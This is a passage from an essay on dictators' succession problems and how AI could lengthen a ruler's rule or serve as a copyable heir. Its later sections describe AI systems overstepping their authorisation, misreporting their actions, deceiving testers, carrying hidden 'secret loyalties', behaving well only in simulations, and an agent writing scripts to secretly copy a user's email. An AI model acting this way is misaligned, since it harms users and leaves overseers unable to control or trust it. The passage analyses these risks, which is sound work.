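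Investors have similar doubts, because even a ruler who keeps his word cannot bind the next one. A bank that makes a twenty-year loan to a country with a 75-year-old dictator depends mostly on his successor to repay it. Olson thought this helped explain why capital flees poor dictatorships for rich democracies, where it earns less. He also observed that a strong dictator with unusually good policies can make a poor country grow very fast, but only for the reigns of one or two dictators.

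Sharman (2024), in *Autocratic Succession and Access to Foreign Finance*, looked for this effect in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2016. Sharman recorded whether each autocracy's constitution had a rule for replacing a chief executive who died, and in which months the country issued a government bond. Autocracies with such a rule issued bonds in 12.7 per cent of months, those without one in 0.2 per cent (two months out of 825), and democracies in 19.5 per cent. After controlling for income, public debt, trade and other differences, autocracies with a succession rule were about 11 percentage points more likely to issue a bond in a given month than autocracies without one.

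The comparison depends on a small, unusual group of countries with no succession rule. Most of them either lacked a permanent constitution or were parliamentary systems, and lenders may have been avoiding whatever disorder had left a country without a constitution. Cameroon is a better test because its rule stayed the same on paper while its practical meaning changed. In 1996 President Paul Biya's government amended the constitution so that the president of the Senate would take over temporarily if Biya died. But there was no Senate, and Biya did not call elections for one until 2013, so for seventeen years nobody held the office named in the rule. Cameroon borrowed little for most of that time, then issued bonds in four months of 2013 and in nine months each of 2015 and 2016. However, its borrowing had begun to rise in 2010, three years before it had a successor, so the rule can explain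 only part of the change.

Biya had good reason to be wary of both successors and predecessors. He became president under a succession rule in 1982, when Ahmadou Ahidjo resigned because of his health. Two years later, Biya stopped a coup that Ahidjo had plotted to regain power.

### The heir who cannot wait

A ruler could try to end the uncertainty by naming an heir. In 1952 the political scientist John Herz described the danger in this, which he called the crown-prince problem. The heir has a motive to hurry the ruler's death because he will then take over, and he gains the means to do so as officials who want a place in the next reign attach themselves to him.

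The heir is in danger too, because a ruler who fears him may strike first. Mao Zedong's first heir, Liu Shaoqi, died in detention in 1969. That year the Chinese Communist Party named his replacement, Lin Biao, in its constitution. Lin died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country after an alleged plot against Mao. Many rulers avoid the risk by naming no heir. Prospect suggests that strongmen also avoid naming one because they believe their project will collapse without them, which they take as a justification for staying on.

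The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that an heir's incentive to seize power depends on his age. Suppose that a ruler is 60, that he and his possible heirs will all live to 75, and that each heir wants only to rule for as long as possible. A son of 35 who waits will inherit at 50 and rule for 25 years. If he seizes power now, he will rule for 40 years, but if he tries and fails he will die, so he gains by trying only if his chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. A brother of 57 who waits will rule for three years, whereas a successful coup would give him 18, so he gains by trying if his chance is better than one in six.

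Primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, therefore gives officials a known successor to support and gives the ruler an heir with reason to be patient. But the son's patience depends on how long he expects to wait and whether he trusts his father. If his father lived to 90, the son would inherit at 65 and rule for only ten years, so he would gain by trying to seize power at any chance of success above one in four. If he thinks there is an even chance that his father will choose another heir before dying, waiting gives him only 12.5 expected years of rule, and he will strike even when his chance of success is a little under one in three.

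Zhou (2023), in *Last step to the throne*, models this mutual fear over time. The ruler must let his heir build up enough power to take over smoothly, but he fears that the heir will use it early. The heir fears dismissal, so he keeps a low profile and gathers power slowly. At the start, the heir is too weak to worry the ruler. Near the end, the ruler has little life left to protect and little reason to look for a new heir. Conflict is therefore most likely midway through their relationship. Zhou also finds that a fixed order of succession may make conflict more likely, because the ruler cannot swap an heir he fears for a safer one. Tullock's argument leaves out this cost of primogeniture.

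An heir can also protect the ruler. A colonel who kills a ruler without an heir may take power immediately, while one who kills a ruler with a capable heir still has to defeat the heir. Researchers including the economists Kai Konrad and Vai-Lam Mui, who modelled the ruler's decision in 2017, conclude that naming a successor can help him survive. Relatives seem to have protected rulers in practice too. Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) studied 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1799 and found that kings with more relatives were less likely to lose their thrones. Male relatives mainly protected a king against rivals outside the family, and female relatives protected him against rivals inside it as well. Although brothers might have been a threat by Tullock's reasoning, they also had an interest in keeping the throne in the family.

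A ruler who has beaten a rival must decide whether to kill him. *The Killing Game*, by Egorov and Sonin, models this choice. Killing the rival gains the ruler a quiet period, because a living rival will try again. But it also gives him a reputation as a killer, and anyone who later defeats him may be too frightened to let him live. A ruler who expects that he may lose power one day therefore has a selfish reason for mercy. Egorov and Sonin found that under hereditary rule, a new ruler has a much stronger incentive to kill the man he replaces, presumably because a deposed king, unlike a deposed general, keeps a claim to the throne that his supporters can rally around.

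### Eldest sons, brothers and elections

Europe's monarchies offer a test of Tullock's argument because they used different rules of succession and changed them at different times. The political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard found that kings of Denmark and Sweden were safer after those countries wrote primogeniture into law. Kokkonen and Sundell later collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800, and distinguished primogeniture from two other systems. In elective monarchies, nobles chose the king, usually from within the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, common in the Slavic states, the throne went to the king's oldest brother before any of his sons.

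A monarch counts as deposed if domestic enemies forced him out or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war. The last column of the table gives a rough yearly risk of being deposed, calculated as the share of monarchs deposed divided by the average length of a reign.

| Succession rule | Monarchs | Share deposed | Average reign (years) | Average age gap to successor (years) | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
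|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| Brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 | 6.3 |

The pattern is what Tullock would expect. Kings with brothers as heirs were the least safe, and brothers were on average less than ten years younger than the kings they followed. Elective kings were slightly safer. They had no crown prince to fear but suffered from uncertainty about the next reign.

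A ruler with a discount rate of 3 per cent would leave alone the mill that sold for 100 and paid 5 a year in tax if his yearly risk of losing power was below 2 per cent. A king who cared about his son's reign as much as his own would not count his own natural death as a loss, so only the risk of deposition would shorten his horizon. He would leave the mill alone at the deposition rate under primogeniture and seize it at the rate under elective monarchy. This comparison overstates the benefit of primogeniture, since only 56 per cent of kings under that rule were followed by a son, but it suggests how a succession rule could affect people outside the court.

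Primogeniture spread through Europe while monarchs were becoming less likely to be murdered. Kokkonen and Sundell cite research by the criminologist Manuel Eisner showing that the murder rate of European monarchs fell from 1.1 per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century to 0.19 in the eighteenth. A simple comparison might therefore credit primogeniture with the effects of stronger states or gentler habits. To avoid this, Kokkonen and Sundell accounted for trends over time, parliaments and the age of the state, and compared monarchs only with others of the same country. They still found that primogeniture made monarchs safer.

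One of their coding decisions may make primogeniture look more successful than it was. They counted a new succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had survived his first year. If a king tried to introduce primogeniture and his son lost the throne at once, the case therefore counts under the old system. The decision was reasonable, because they wanted to study laws that people obeyed, and such failures were probably too few to explain a gap of 33 percentage points. They also got similar results when they classified states by long-standing practice instead of law.

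Primogeniture made successions more stable but produced younger kings. They came to the throne at 26 on average, against 35 where brothers inherited, and some were children. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* explains that elections and brother succession produced adult kings who were readier to lead an army, which mattered a great deal in the earlier centuries. Olson added that a king's eldest son has almost no chance of being the most talented person for the job. He thought dynasties could still be good for subjects, because agreeing on a mediocre heir may do a country less harm than a war over the best one. By 1801, every surviving European monarchy had adopted primogeniture.

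### Sons, parties and constitutions

Few modern dictators call themselves kings, but some have tried to pass power to their sons. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, assembled data on 258 autocrats since the Second World War who were not monarchs and had ruled for at least three years. He found 22 cases in which hereditary succession was possible. In seven, the ruler had been in power before his party existed. Five of these seven rulers groomed their sons, and all five sons took office. In the other fifteen, the party was older than the ruler's leadership, and only three rulers installed a son.

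Brownlee, following Tullock, argues that officials fear an open struggle over the succession. If their party has chosen a leader before, they trust it to do so again and see no reason to accept the ruler's son. If it has not, they settle for the son, the one candidate everyone can recognise. With only 22 cases, a few different outcomes would change the percentages considerably, but the gap between five out of seven and three out of fifteen is large.

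It is easier for an heir to take office than to keep it. Ramfis Trujillo took control of the Dominican Republic after assassins killed his father in May 1961, but American pressure forced him out before the end of the year. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad survived a coup attempt in 1983 by his brother Rifaat, the kind of danger Tullock expected from a relative of similar age. Hafez arranged for his son Bashar to succeed him, and Bashar took over smoothly when Hafez died in June 2000. But that arrangement could not make soldiers defend Bashar a generation later. Rebels crossed the country in less than two weeks, most of the army did not fight for him, and he fled to Russia on 8 December 2024.

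Most dictators leave succession to a constitution, at least officially. Frantz and Stein (2017), in *Countering Coups*, find that formal succession rules protect dictators from coup attempts. They argue that the rules give some ambitious insiders more to gain from waiting than from plotting, so plotters have trouble recruiting them. This is their explanation for why a dictator would accept rules that could in principle regulate his own removal. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, argues that such rules matter more for modern dictatorships than parties or hereditary succession do. In her account, a good rule reduces the threat of coups so that the present ruler can leave peacefully, and gives the designated successor enough power to take over peacefully.

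These two aims conflict. A successor with his own offices, budget and allies can take over easily when the ruler dies, but he can also seize power before then. Choosing a vice-president with no power avoids that danger but leaves him too weak to take over when he is needed. Meng's argument implies that rulers can give an heir a level of power between these extremes, and perhaps some do. But Zhou's model gives a reason to doubt that the balance lasts, since an heir tends to gain strength over time.

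Succession rules may also be a result of rulers' safety rather than a cause of it. In another working paper, Sharman argues that autocrats name successors when the threat of a coup is already low. Naming an heir is too dangerous for a ruler who fears a coup. If so, rulers with succession rules would tend to be safer even if the rules had no effect. This objection applies less to Kokkonen and Sundell's study, because a law of primogeniture usually outlived the king who made it, and later kings inherited the rule whether or not they felt secure. Nobody has a comparably long record for modern constitutions, which dictators can rewrite at will.

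An autocracy can have a succession rule without its leaders being bound by it. Nguyen Phu Trong, the general secretary of Vietnam's Communist Party, died on 19 July 2024, and the Central Committee peacefully elected To Lam to replace him on 3 August. The procedure worked partly because the contest was already over. To Lam had previously been the minister of public security, and anti-corruption investigations had removed several of the other leading candidates in the months before Trong's death.

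China's Communist Party spent the decades after Mao building customs for replacing its leaders, including a limit of two five-year terms as president. Hu Jintao handed over to Xi Jinping on schedule in 2012 and 2013. Xi's government abolished the term limit in 2018, and he took a third term as party leader in October 2022. The Politburo Standing Committee he presented then included nobody of the usual age for an heir. He will be 74 when the next party congress is due, in 2027. The customs lasted only until a leader had both the wish and the strength to drop them, although they had seemed established after a successful handover. This fits Olson's logic, because a party that could have enforced the limit against Xi could also have removed him.

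### What changes when a dictator dies

The death of a dictator usually does not end his regime. Sharman cites an estimate by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz that when an autocrat dies in office, his regime has a 25 per cent chance of giving way to a democracy or a new autocracy. The risk is presumably greater where power rests on the ruler's personal relationships. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026*, by a historian of the ancient world, argues that such regimes often do not survive a succession, and that rulers make this worse by refusing to have a clear heir.

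Policy can change a great deal even when the regime survives. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied the deaths of 57 national leaders from illness or accident and found that growth changed lastingly when an autocrat died suddenly, but not when a democratic leader did. They estimated that a typical difference in quality between leaders changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Over a twenty-year reign, that would make a country about a third richer or correspondingly poorer.

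Growth rose after some of these deaths and fell after others, so subjects stand to gain most from an autocrat's death if he is one of the worst. In a later study, Jones and Olken compared assassination attempts that killed an autocrat with serious attempts that failed. A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after a successful attempt than after a failed one. Luck often decides whether a bullet hits, so this is good evidence that killing one autocrat can change how a country chooses its rulers, though most of these killings did not.

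In a chapter from which Econlib (2005) published extracts, Caplan argued that succession was "the key to longevity" for totalitarian regimes. He observed that the main ones did not last long in their extreme form. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing after Stalin died in 1953, and the Chinese could resume fairly normal lives under Deng Xiaoping, after Mao's death in 1976. Caplan concluded that anything that helped rulers solve the problem of succession would be a great danger.

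According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan argued that successors relax because of news from abroad. The next generation of leaders can see that other countries are richer and freer, and they lose faith in the sacrifices their own system demands. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant, but then it would fall behind its rivals, who have better technology and armies. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma.

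*Econlib's The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* adds an explanation based on who gets to the top. Revolutions favour bloodthirsty, risk-taking true believers, while a stable regime attracts cautious careerists, who outnumber the believers after two generations. One reader suggested instead that a brutal dictator removes everybody nearly as brutal as he is, because they are most able to overthrow him, so only milder men remain when he dies.

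A simpler explanation for why the successors of Stalin and Mao were milder is regression to the mean. Stalin and Mao were two of the most murderous rulers in history, so almost anybody who followed them would have been less extreme. Successors can also be worse. Stalin killed far more people than Lenin, whom he succeeded. These points weaken Caplan's account of why successors soften, but much of his practical point still holds, because even if each new ruler were a random draw, an extreme regime would be unlikely to stay extreme through several successions.

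Torigian argues in *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* that the struggles after Stalin and Mao were more a settling of scores than a contest between visions of the future, contrary to the usual account in which reformers defeated hardliners within the party. If so, a desire for milder rule among their colleagues does not explain why Khrushchev and Deng won. But milder rule did not depend on who won. Stalin's heirs released about a million prisoners within weeks of his death, before any of them had defeated the others. They had spent years wondering whether Stalin would arrest them, so they had their own reasons to want less terror, whatever they thought of the West.

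The softening in China may not have been permanent. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei describes a moment in 1987 when the party might have given its reform-minded leader, Zhao Ziyang, more authority to loosen its control. The Central Committee did not approve the change, and Pei thinks in retrospect that it always had less than a 50% chance. The army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989. As the interview's title indicates, Pei believes that China has since gone back towards totalitarian rule. On that reading, the successions after Mao brought several decades of milder rule, which ended under a leader who came to power in a later succession.

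### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest case for Caplan, because it has passed power from father to son twice without a lasting relaxation. Kim Il-sung died in July 1994 and his son Kim Jong-il in December 2011. Each heir was young enough to wait, as Tullock recommended, and Kim Jong-il's son, Kim Jong Un, was in his late twenties when he took over. Kim Jong Un had a possible rival, his uncle and adviser Jang Song-thaek, executed in 2013. American and South Korean officials blamed the regime for the 2017 nerve-agent attack in Malaysia that killed another possible rival, Kim Jong Un's half-brother Kim Jong-nam.

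Caplan's ideas about heirs do not fit the Kims well. He thinks hereditary rulers face the least selection for ruthlessness, because they did not have to fight for power, and are the most likely to give it up peacefully. The reader who proposed that dictators eliminate brutal rivals explained North Korea by arguing that a father can trust his son, and so can choose and train one to be as ruthless as he is. Another reader, John Alcorn, doubted this because a ruler has few sons to choose from and brutality may skip a generation.

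Isolation is a better explanation on Caplan's terms, but it has a weakness too. Kim Jong Un went to school in Switzerland, where he saw a richer and freer country at first hand, and he still kept his father's system. In El Podcast's *How North Korea's Dictatorship Endures*, the historian Fyodor Tertitskiy attributes the regime's survival to isolation, terror, the interests of its elite and its nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons may matter most to the argument, because they let a country fall far behind its rivals without much fear of invasion, which removes one side of Caplan's dilemma. The elite's interests also matter, because an heir who loses his faith may still keep the system going if he and everyone around him expect to die in its collapse.

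North Korea's Kim dynasty has preserved the family's rule better than its doctrine. Kim Il-sung spent his life promising to reunite Korea, by war and later by negotiation, and his son kept reunification as official policy. In January 2024 Kim Jong Un abandoned that goal, and nobody in the country had the power to hold him to it. He declared the South a hostile foreign state, asked his parliament to remove reunification from the constitution, and demolished the arch his father had built in Pyongyang to celebrate it.

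## How AI could lengthen a ruler's tenure or replace an heir

After Kim Il-sung died, his grandson eventually abandoned the goal of reunification. AI might one day enforce a dead ruler's wishes, and it might also make a living ruler safer. A ruler's yearly risk of losing power is roughly the sum of the risks that his own officers remove him, that crowds drive him out, that a foreign army defeats him, and that he dies. A successor who changes course does not shorten the ruler's tenure, but a ruler who cares about what happens after his death will want to prevent that too. AI would have to counter each danger in a different way, and removing one can make another worse.

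### Officers and engineers

Insiders have removed more autocrats since the Second World War than anyone else, so machines that cannot change sides would protect a ruler most against coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A ruler whose AI systems were loyal to him alone could escape that check and later replace even the allies who had helped him to power.

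This would take AI and robots far more advanced than those of 2025, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. The machines would also have to obey the ruler rather than the law or the army's chain of command. In one of their scenarios, this happens even though nobody planned to seize power. Two countries are close to war, and one hurriedly buys military robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but do not settle which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

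Officers in an autocracy would probably know in advance that machines were going to replace them. In the earlier example, a minister's loyalty was worth 250 to him under a settled heir, and a general's coup would bring him 375 if it succeeded. If the minister expects machines to take over his work in three years, loyalty is worth only 30 to him, and he gains by joining any coup with more than an 8 per cent chance of success. The ruler could promise him a pension, but no court could enforce the promise. The ruler is therefore in most danger during the period before the machines can replace his officers.

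The same technology could make coups easier. A plotter today has to recruit people who may betray him, but he could do without most of them if he commanded enough machines. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about such coups, whether by heads of state, generals or leaders of AI companies. They also warn of "secret loyalties", where a system appears to serve the government but actually serves whoever had it built. Such a system could pass its loyalty on to later systems it helps develop. Researchers have so far produced only crude versions of such deception, and methods of detecting it will improve, but inspectors may have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting.

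A dictator with a machine army would worry less about hundreds of officers and more about a few engineers and the people who give them orders. He could watch this small group more closely, but each member could do him far more harm than a colonel could.

### Crowds and foreign armies

Revolts are a smaller part of the risk to most rulers because, as Olson argued, few subjects will accept the danger of starting one. When revolts succeed, it is often because soldiers will not fight for the regime, as happened with most of Bashar al-Assad's army in 2024. If machines that always obeyed replaced soldiers, revolts could no longer succeed this way.

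AI could also watch the population. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider the extreme case of a regime that assigns one loyal AI system to each person. They estimate that renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Running them constantly would cost nearly $88,000 a year for each subject, more than income per head in almost any country. But the price of computing has fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the yearly cost below $900. They think a dominant regime could manage with much less surveillance, because it mainly needs to stop people from acquiring powerful weapons or building a rival power. This is close to Mises's view that a ruler's safety depends on keeping weapons from his subjects.

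Forethought is least sure about computer security, since one successful attack might disable a regime that ran everything on the same systems. 80,000 Hours adds that new technology might help resistance movements by making information easier to share. Surveillance also does not reduce discontent, so a ruler who relied on it would be in danger whenever it failed.

Foreign powers are harder to deal with, because a ruler's control stops at his border. Hitler said his Reich would last a thousand years, but other countries destroyed it after twelve. Outsiders can also undermine a regime without invading. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the Japanese government decided it needed them.

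AI could protect a ruler from this danger if it gave his country a large military lead over every other. But only one country can have such a lead, so AI can't protect every dictator this way, and the dictator of a middling country might be less safe than before. His best protection may still be nuclear weapons like North Korea's, which make an invasion too dangerous. Davidson and colleagues accept that other states could prevent a ruler who controls only one country from entrenching himself for good. They suggest that an irreversible treaty not to interfere in one another's affairs might remove this obstacle. Governments that signed it would have to permanently give up the option of acting against a neighbour whose conduct they could not foresee.

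A ruler who bought his machines abroad would depend on foreigners in another way. The supplier could build them to be loyal to itself, so the machines guarding him might serve a foreign power.

### A ruler who does not age

Anders Sandberg, a researcher then at Oxford who studies the long-term future, estimated how much longer dictators would stay in power if they did not age. He used a database of political leaders and a statistical model to estimate how a leader's age changes his yearly chance of losing power. Without ageing, dictators' average tenure of about twelve years rose by only four. Sandberg attributed this to relatively few dictators dying at home in bed and most being brought down by the ambitious people around them.

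One reply is that the rare entrenched ruler matters more than the average tenure. Suppose that, after an end to ageing, 98 of every 100 dictators still ruled for twelve years, but the other two ruled for 1,000. The average tenure would rise to about 32 years, and those two would account for more than 60 per cent of the hundred's combined years in power. Sandberg's data could hardly reveal such a group, because every ruler in the data aged.

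The four extra years also depend on the other dangers that dictators face. If every risk is constant from year to year, an average tenure of 12 years means that a dictator's rule has about an 8.3 per cent chance of ending each year. If ending ageing raises the average to 16 years, the annual risk falls to 6.25 per cent, so ageing accounts for about 2.1 percentage points of the original risk and everything else for 6.25. The table shows what happens if AI reduces the other risks but not the risk from ageing.

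| Yearly risk from everything except ageing | Average tenure if he ages (years) | Average tenure if he does not (years) | Years gained by ending ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 3.1% | 19 | 32 | 13 |
| 1% | 32 | 100 | 68 |
| 0.1% | 46 | 1,000 | 954 |
| None | 48 | No limit | No limit |

Ending ageing adds little to a ruler's tenure if his colonels will probably remove him before he dies, but a great deal if they can't remove him. The constant death rate is unrealistic, since it gives a man who takes power at 55 another 48 years on average. A more realistic rate would make the gain even larger for a ruler who can't be overthrown.

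A fairly patient ruler seizes the mill unless his hazard is 2 per cent or lower. In the table, ending ageing alone leaves his hazard at 6.25 per cent, so he still seizes it. Removing every risk except ageing leaves it at about 2.1 per cent, where he is almost indifferent. Owners would therefore gain little from a cure for ageing alone.

A cure for aging could even make coups more likely. Tullock's 35-year-old son had reason to wait because his father would die at 75. If the father never aged, the son would gain nothing by waiting, and if he cared only about ruling, he would attempt a coup whenever it had any chance of success. Ministers who stay loyal because they hope to get the top job would lose that hope too. If the cure also kept rivals young, they would have more years of life to lose in a failed coup, which might deter some of them. Sandberg's calculation leaves out these effects because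 it changes only the effect of age.

In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a paper for a 2025 conference, Nyrup found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He tested whether dictators were living longer, had become harder to remove, or were coming to power later in life, and found more support for the first two than for the last. If dictators keep becoming harder to remove, they move down the table, and an estimate based on past dictators will understate what a cure for ageing would do for them. Nyrup also links the rise in age to lower growth, more repression and more international conflict. Longer lives would help with these problems only if old dictators govern badly because they have few years left. Papaioannou and van Zanden's later explanation, that power changes a ruler and cuts him off from good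 information, suggests otherwise.

Rulers have long wanted to extend their lives. According to 80,000 Hours, Kim Il-sung put public money into longevity research and received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. In September 2025, an open microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, discussing longevity. Putin, through his interpreter, talked about repeated organ transplants and even immortality, and Xi replied that people might live to 150 this century. The exchange suggests that the idea interests them, but it was small talk and is weak evidence of what either man would do.

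Forethought suggests that AGI might speed up medical research enough to end ageing. Nobody knows whether it could do so in time for a ruler who is already old. A ruler who did not age could still die in an accident or be assassinated, which is one reason he might prefer an AI heir that the regime can copy.

### An heir that can be copied

Forethought argues that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that faithfully pursued almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. It claims only that someone could do this with enough effort, not that anyone will.

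Replacing an heir with AI begins with storing the ruler's values. Writing preserves a ruler's words but not what he would have thought about cases he never considered. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology creates. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of the ruler's brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing with him how to apply his wishes in difficult cases. Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by keeping many copies in different places and correcting any copy that differs from the rest.

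To act well, an executor must also learn about a changing world. Human values seem to be mixed up with habits and ways of thinking, so experience changes them. If the same is true of AI, an executor that had governed for a century might no longer share the ruler's values. Forethought's main remedy is to let the least experienced systems make the most important decisions. When a hard case arises, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original system, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks it to decide. The institution often resets systems with routine jobs to a state it has already tested. Systems that have learned less supervise those that must learn over long periods.

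Majority votes among copies of an AI reduce random errors. If each copy independently misjudges one case in ten, the majority among three copies will be wrong in 2.8 per cent of cases, and among eleven in about 0.03 per cent. But if one case in a hundred misleads every copy in the same way, adding copies cannot bring the error rate below 1 per cent. Forethought therefore proposes giving copies different accounts of the same case, with the arguments in a different order, and treating disagreement between them as a warning.

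Even so, somebody has to choose what to tell a copy that knows nothing of the past two hundred years. Suppose the ruler ordered his executor never to give up a province, and its people now all want to leave. The copy's decision may depend on whether it first hears about their wishes or about the war in which he won the province. Courtiers gained power by controlling what reached the king, and the systems that brief the copy would have a similar power. Forethought would let some copies judge what the others should hear, and expects this to make the choice less arbitrary but not to remove the problem.

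A permanent regime would need an executor that very rarely drifts from its instructions. An executor with a 1 per cent chance each year of drifting unnoticed has only a 37 per cent chance of remaining faithful for a century. For a 90 per cent chance of remaining faithful for a thousand years, the yearly chance of drift would have to be about one in ten thousand. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift, but says that this step and building loyal AI in the first place are less certain than the rest of the argument.

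A human dynasty rarely keeps a founder's policies for a hundred years, so a ruler might still consider an AI executor the best heir available, even if it had a 1 per cent chance each year of drifting from his policies.

### The executor as a rival

An AI executor would have to be as strong as the council of elders that Olson's absolute ruler cannot allow. To carry out a dead ruler's will, it would need enough force to defeat his generals, his relatives and foreign governments. It could not safely wait until his death to acquire that force, so it would need to have it, or be able to take it, while he was alive. Because it could then remove him, he would have to be certain of its loyalty.

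How certain a ruler needs to be that an AI executor won't turn on him depends on how much he cares about what happens after he dies. If he receives 10 a year, discounts the future at 3 per cent and has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing power, his office is worth 200 to him. An executor with a 1 per cent chance each year of turning on him would reduce that to about 167, so he should build it only if posthumous obedience is worth more than three years' income to him. If the chance were one in a thousand, the reduction would be only about 4. A ruler who cares only about his own lifetime should not build an executor.

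An AI executor seems to avoid the crown-prince problem, since a loyal system would not try to take the throne and one that does not age has no reason to hurry. But a disloyal system could also wait, perhaps until the ruler had dismissed his last human guards. Decades of good service would therefore be weak evidence of its loyalty.

He could instead test it, as Forethought suggests, by putting copies into many simulated situations, including crises, to see what they do. But some situations are hard to simulate convincingly, and a disloyal system might misbehave only when it could tell that the situation was real. The ruler's death may be hard to simulate, because a system with access to everything the state knows would have many ways to check whether he was really dead. Forethought therefore proposes examining the system's internal workings as well as its behaviour, and considers this probably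 achievable for an institution willing to spend a great deal on AI that people can understand.

Few rulers could do this examination themselves. The inspectors could falsely certify the executor's loyalty, so they would become a new council of elders. The ruler might set several teams to check one another, as some dictators divide their armies. Davidson and colleagues similarly advise democracies to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. A dictator who divided his machines in this way would be safer from his engineers, but he would lose some of the undivided control that made the machines attractive.

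The ruler would also have to decide whether the executor should obey his orders or follow values he had given it. If it obeyed only his orders, then after his death it would have only old ones, which may not fit new cases. If it followed his values, it might refuse him when he changed his mind. For example, if he had told it to protect his subjects' property and later wanted to seize the mills to pay for a war, it might stop him. No court can do that under an autocrat, and by Olson's definition he would no longer be one. Forethought notes that AI systems with fixed goals might let rivals make binding compromises for the same reason. Mill-owners would welcome such an executor, so the certainty that a ruler needs about his heir might also make his promises believable, but he would have to be willing to give up his freedom to change course.

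### Whether current systems keep within their authority

Companies already sell AI agents, which are programs that carry out a user's tasks on a computer with little supervision. These agents are a long way from governing a country, but one that goes beyond its instructions fails at an executor's most basic duty.

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real cases in which an AI agent exceeded its authority and developed them into tests. In one case, an agent with permission to read a programmers' forum posted sensitive code there under the user's name. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent, depending on the model, the software around it and how much it reasoned before acting. Agents that completed more tasks were no better at staying within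 their authority, and more reasoning did not reliably help. In matched tests, agents overstepped in 23.5 per cent of runs under ordinary pressures such as vague instructions, and in 17.6 per cent when someone deliberately tried to mislead them.

The tests used situations that were likely to make an agent misbehave, so they do not imply that one in five everyday tasks will go wrong. Evidence from everyday use tends to miss failures, because it consists mostly of those that people notice and report. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 261 of 695 cases as ones in which an agent went beyond the task as the user understood it. According to ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined more than 183,000 conversations that users had shared publicly and found 698 incidents in which a system had acted against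 its user's intentions or hidden what it had done. The rise in incidents has since levelled off, but the more serious ones have increased about sevenfold, from 1.9 to 14.1 every thirty days.

Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported in September that OpenAI had decided for safety reasons not to release a model planned for October. In internal tests, the model tended to go beyond what testers had authorised without checking with them, and it did not always report its actions accurately. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. An AI executor carrying out a dead ruler's instructions would face this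 trade-off with no user to consult. If it stopped whenever it was in doubt, it would be useless to him, but if it kept going, it would soon be making policy in his name.

Clearer instructions would not solve all of this. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the related GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes took actions it had concluded were outside its permission, for example because it judged them harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. OpenAI has also said that more than 1,000 of its agents took part in a July incident that targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If so many agents can go wrong together, votes among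 copies may offer less protection than calculations that assume independent errors would suggest.

Resets have their own difficulties. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026. After a reset of its working memory, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist hidden instructions from outsiders. If so, training meant to stop outsiders from turning the agent against its user led it to act against its user anyway. Forethought proposes a different kind of reset, to a state that the institution has thoroughly tested, so the incident is only a mild warning about its proposal.

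These are commercial products that competing companies developed quickly. Forethought expects that a regime without rivals could use slower and more expensive methods, and that its executor would not need to be more intelligent than a human. The failures of 2026 therefore do not show that a loyal executor is impossible. They do mean that a ruler who wanted one now could not have the certainty that Olson's logic requires, and the tests of authority suggest that more capable models will not automatically provide it. A dictator would also have to answer the question that the computer scientist Stuart Russell put to AI companies in November: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

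### How likely permanent rule is

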